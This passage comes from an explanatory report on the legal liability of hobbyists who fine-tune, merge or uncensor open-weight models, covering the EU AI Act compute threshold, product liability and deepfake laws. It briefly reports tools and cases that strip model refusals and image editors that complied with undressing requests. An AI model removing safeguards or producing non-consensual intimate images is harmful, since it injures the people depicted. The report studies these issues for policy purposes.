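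These groups enforce rules, mostly about giving credit and not stealing one another's work. A member who copies someone's model can lose their membership, and one interviewee said nobody serious wanted to risk being flagged by the community. But the groups didn't strictly enforce rules against models that could cause explicit harm, unless the harm affected members.

The pattern is the same as on r/LocalLLaMA. Makers are in the group and can complain when somebody copies their work, but a woman whose face somebody has copied usually isn't in the group and may never learn that the model exists.

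All 19 interviewees recognised that models of children or of identifiable people could do serious harm, and 12 thought that websites must act firmly against such models. One had found pornographic pictures that others had made with his model against his wishes. Another tested other people's models before merging them into hers, because she had come across harmful ones. Several distrusted Civitai, and one worried that people might question his training data just because his work appeared there.

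The other seven had doubts about strict rules. Some said they couldn't promise a model was safe when it was built on someone else's base model and strangers could do what they liked with it. One, who makes joke pictures of footballers, thought a ban on depicting real people would be unfair to him. Another remarked that "ethics are boring" and said people make offensive models because audiences want them.

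Written policies influenced makers' work less, partly because makers found them vague. Civitai's guidance is to take care about what they include, whereas a friend on Discord can name a base model to avoid. One interviewee said that the community takes new rules very personally, and Kang and colleagues infer that abrupt changes could drive makers to other sites. The Discord archivists of May 2025 similarly moved their models elsewhere.

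Community members sometimes object to requests for reasons beyond the group's own interests. Ghosh and colleagues describe a bounty whose ethics other users publicly questioned. The requester replied that the woman in the sample pictures was his wife. Nobody could check this, the woman had no way to confirm or deny her consent, and the users who objected had no power to act on their concerns.

Interviews with nineteen volunteers can show what kinds of norms exist, but not how common they are. All of the volunteers lived in the United States, only three were women, and some came through other interviewees, which favours people who know each other. In pilot interviews, Kang and colleagues noticed people giving answers that made them look good, and changed their questions to reduce this. They also relied on what people said they do, without checking it against the models those people had published.

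More importantly, most of the 19 participants made things like anime characters, hairstyles and fashion. Whoever uploaded 975 celebrity models to Civitai is unlikely to have volunteered for a 90-minute Zoom discussion of responsible AI that paid a $35 gift card.

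## What the law asks of a person who modifies a model

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of text and uploads the result to Hugging Face, free, under a username. If the original were a Llama model and the changes broke its licence, Meta could send a notice, as it did to Heretic. A regulator or an injured stranger would have to rely on a duty under the general law. As of December 2026, the EU, the UK and the US impose few such duties on people who aren't running a business, and most of those concern sexual images.

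### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers, meaning people or companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the European market under their own name. Providers can live anywhere, so an American who uploads a model can be one. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has been able to fine these providers since 2 August 2026.

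The Act doesn't specify when a person who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the Act classes the original as posing systemic risk.

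Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The hobbyist's training run therefore takes:

6 × 8 billion parameters × 10 million tokens = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

The threshold, a third of 10²³ operations, is about 3.3 × 10²², some 70,000 times the computation in the hobbyist's run. A gaming card doing 10 trillion useful operations a second would finish that run in about 13 hours but would need more than a century to reach the threshold.

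The fallback figure is the stricter one here. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the same formula. A third of that is 500,000 times the compute used in the hobbyist's run. Because the model's size affects both sides equally, the test is whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, or 5 trillion in this case. A merge involves no training, so it can't exceed the threshold however much it changes the model's behaviour.

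The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. A modifier who met it would have to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model posed systemic risk. A free and open-source licence would exempt the modifier from most of the paperwork, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary. Llama's licence doesn't qualify because it restricts use.

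The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these duties. The duties on general-purpose models are in Articles 51 to 55, and the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56. The one-third test is in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission could change it without new legislation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

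### Small changes that the threshold misses

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls the rule a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications need the least computing. Gomes cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the safeguards of a model that OpenAI hosted. The amount of computing is a reasonable guide to how much a model has learned since its developer documented it, but a poor guide to whether somebody has removed its refusals, which Heretic can do in minutes.

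Removing safeguards from one of the most advanced open models could in principle meet the wider test, a significant change in systemic risk. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission intends to judge changes case by case. But the Commission's summary says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and explains that phrase with the one-third figure. A hobbyist who uncensors a very large model therefore runs a small risk of becoming its provider, with almost no risk for an 8-billion-parameter model.

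It's less clear who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick interprets the guidelines as leaving compliance with the original provider, even for changes made by others. This can hardly require Meta to document thousands of strangers' fine-tunes, which it has no way of tracking. Orrick also sees a possible exception when the modifier markets the model under their own name. Nearly every hobbyist publishes under their own username, so applying that exception to them would cancel the Commission's rule.

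### Hobby, business or app

Hobbyists have a second protection, because the Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", though a free model can still be part of one. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, quotes the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which occasional supplies by hobbyists shouldn't normally count as commercial, but regularity and the supplier's intentions matter too. The most prolific copier of uncensored models supplies them more than occasionally, but that account may still not be a business. It's also unclear how much a donation button matters.

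A hobbyist who publishes an app faces different rules, because the Act treats weights with a user interface, such as a Hugging Face Space, as an AI system and not just a model. Free and open-source systems are exempt from many of the rules for AI systems. The exceptions, quoted by OpenForum Europe, include the practices banned by Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50. Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act* warns that the duties on chatbots and image generators apply whether or not they are open source.

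One of those duties is to mark output as AI-generated in a form that computers can read. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Hobbyists have less protection here because the Act also covers anyone who "puts into service" a system, and its definition of that phrase doesn't mention commerce. Someone who runs a free image generator as a hobby could plausibly have this duty.

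Neither Britain nor the US federal government has a general AI statute. California's law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 200 million times as many as the hobbyist's training run used.

### If the model hurts somebody

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers weren't careless. Software now counts as a product, and the directive's preamble says that providers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. Mondaq's *Will the EU's New Product Liability Directive Result in an Expanded Definition* adds that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can also be a defendant, which seems to describe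 fine-tuning.

But the directive excludes free and open-source software that somebody develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so our hobbyist is probably safe. It is unclear, though, whether a file of weights counts as free and open-source software, especially under a licence like Llama's. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can also count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart by an association of privacy professionals, so a maker who requires an email address before each download might lose the exclusion.

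If a company builds a hobbyist's free model into a product it sells, the company, not the hobbyist, is liable for the defects. This seems sensible, since the company could have tested the model and has money to pay damages.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. A violation of privacy isn't enough by itself. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude would have to prove that she suffered a psychological injury and that a defect caused it, which is difficult when the model did what its maker intended.

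A directive also depends on national laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for all 27 member states, but in June many weren't making progress, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. Victims in a country that misses the deadline generally can't sue a private person under the directive and have to use the old law. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the UK still has the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which gives a defence to people who supplied a product neither in the course of business nor for profit.

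In most American states, strict product liability applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing products. Someone hurt by a free model would normally have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the maker was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm.

Causation is a serious obstacle. Even a scam victim who could identify the model behind an email would have to show that the scam wouldn't have happened without it, when thousands of similar models were easy to download.

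The user's act is another obstacle to holding the modifier liable, since courts often decline to hold a defendant responsible for somebody else's deliberate crime. They are less likely to decline when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Someone who advertises a modified model for writing ransomware would therefore have a weaker defence than someone who removed a model's refusals to write horror stories. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and point to the user's crime.

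The victim must also find the maker. An American court can order a website to identify an anonymous user, usually after the victim has shown some evidence for the claim, but the account may lead only to an email address or to somebody abroad. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, observe that attribution and accountability "thin out at every step" as people modify models and upload them again. If the harmful behaviour came from a merge of five strangers' models, the victim would need to work out which of the five caused it. Even if the victim identifies the person responsible, that person might have no money to pay damages.

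### Laws against sexual images and the tools that make them

Laws on sexual images avoid some of these difficulties because prosecutors and regulators can act without proving that a particular tool caused a particular injury. These laws differ in whether they target images or tools.

| Law | What it prohibits | Status | Does it cover publishing a likeness adapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Publishing intimate images of real people without consent, including AI fakes; websites must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Offence since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 | No |
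| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Making fake intimate images of adults without consent, or asking somebody to make them | In force since early 2026 | Not directly |
| UK Crime and Policing Bill | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to produce child abuse images | Introduced in February 2025; in the House of Lords at the start of 2026 | Only if designed for such images |
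| EU AI Act, amended Article 5 | Supplying or using AI systems that make intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 | Unclear, though an app built on one could be covered |

The Take It Down Act was presumably one of the new laws that Civitai cited when it banned models of real people, although the Act restricts images, not models. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the Act's removal requirement. A website that hosts only adapters has nothing to remove except sample pictures that break the rule.

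The British bill is the only one of the four laws that explicitly mentions adapting a tool. Someone who fine-tuned a model to produce child abuse images would commit the offence before anyone used it, and could face up to five years in prison. Possessing the training pictures was already a crime. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban tools that undress people in photographs. British Acts often come into force in stages, so anyone making or adapting a tool there has to check when each offence takes effect as well as what it covers.

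The EU's ban covers more than tools openly advertised for abuse. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* gives its starting date as 2 December 2026, three days before the latest evidence here. A provider breaks the rule by supplying a system intended to make the forbidden images. It also breaks the rule by supplying a system without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result that users can get without significant technical changes. The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, although small companies face the lower of the two.

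This second test depends on what the system does, so a maker can't avoid it by describing the system in blander terms. If someone builds an app on one of the image editors that complied with AI Forensics' undressing request and adds no safeguards, the app seems to be the kind of system the ban describes, even if its page never mentions nudity.

The law is less clear about adapters. The ban covers AI systems, and a file that does nothing until someone loads it into another model is probably not a system by itself. But loading an adapter takes only a few clicks, and if regulators don't consider that a "significant technical modification", the developer of an image program might have to guard against likeness adapters. Under the amended Act's preamble, regulators should take open-source release into account when they decide which corrections are reasonable. Presumably, nobody has to recall weights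 that other people have already downloaded.

The ban also doesn't cover most people who make the images at home, because the Act imposes no duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to cover them. According to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*, EU lawmakers have provisionally agreed to extend the offences on child abuse material to AI-generated images.

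### Has anyone been taken to court?

There seems to be no widely known lawsuit or prosecution of an individual in the EU, the UK or the US simply for publishing a modified model. The closest cases all involve something beyond publication.

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that digitally undressed women in photographs, but those operators were running a service, not just modifying a model. That December, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen credentials to get into its hosted models and had built software to bypass the safeguards, and it later named several of the people it held responsible. This is probably the closest case to a claim against a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals, although theft of access was central to it. In a 2024 Wisconsin case, federal prosecutors charged a man with using Stable Diffusion to make sexual images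 of minors, but the charges concerned the images, not any model.

Makers may have faced legal threats despite the lack of cases, because private notices like the one to Heretic rarely reach a court and an investigation may stay secret for years. But even ten unreported cases would be one for every 300,000 models on Hugging Face.

### Should modifiers be liable?

The main argument for liability is that the modifier knows what changed. The original developer tested a different model and can't foresee every alteration, while the user may not know that anyone removed a safeguard. If the law excuses the modifier and the original developer isn't to blame, the victim bears the loss. Gomes lists product liability as one remedy against people who remove safeguards, but concedes that liability doesn't address non-commercial misuse. That gap is large under the new directive, which excludes most hobbyists.

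The main argument against liability is that it would deter the wrong people. Suppose that one published model in 100,000 leads to a successful claim, which costs the maker $50,000. The average cost is 50 cents a model, too little to persuade anyone to run a safety test. But a cautious person who has savings and publishes under a real name may stop publishing to avoid the risk of owing $50,000, while an anonymous maker of hacking tools ignores it. Rocketry clubs spread such costs through group insurance, but model makers have no comparable club.

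Liability for carelessness could also discourage honest documentation. A maker who warns that a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice helps its users, but also creates evidence that they knew about the danger. Makers might therefore test less and write less. A rule that counted a clear warning in the maker's favour would reduce this problem, though it wouldn't help a victim who never saw the warning.

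Liability based on purpose seems easier to defend. A person who builds a tool for making abuse images, or sells a model as a way to write ransomware, has chosen to enable harm, and a rule against that would burden ordinary fine-tuners very little. The rule would leave out many people who modify models, including most makers of general-purpose uncensored models. Whether the law should reach them depends mostly on how much harm their models add, which nobody has measured.

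### Did fear of the law change anything?

The evidence comes from organisations that can be located, such as the gun-file publisher that began screening out New Jersey residents. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading models from people in the EU, citing the unpredictable regulatory environment. The Llama 3.2 licence denied individuals living there the rights to those models, so a law aimed at companies also restricted European hobbyists. Data protection seems to have worried Meta more than liability did. In July 2025 Civitai blocked visitors from Britain, saying it couldn't meet the requirements of the Online Safety Act, the country's main law on harmful online content. People could still get in with software that disguises their location, and there don't seem to be figures on how many did.

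Both companies faced specific duties and possible fines, so these cases are reasonable evidence that regulation changes what companies offer, but weak evidence about how it affects individuals. Nobody seems to have surveyed hobbyists on whether fear of being sued stopped them from publishing a model.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, shows why such a survey would need careful questions. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on the developer's duties only after spending more than $10 million and using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Critics warned that the bill would frighten open-source developers, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Hobbyists faced no real legal risk under the final text, but people who hadn't read it could easily have thought they did.

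The EU's new ban offers a better test. Researchers could run AI Forensics' prototype checker monthly on Hugging Face's most-used image editors and compare the number that can undress people with the number of apps the ban doesn't affect. This would show whether the law removed the tools. Tracking the makers of deleted apps would show how many had moved to another site.
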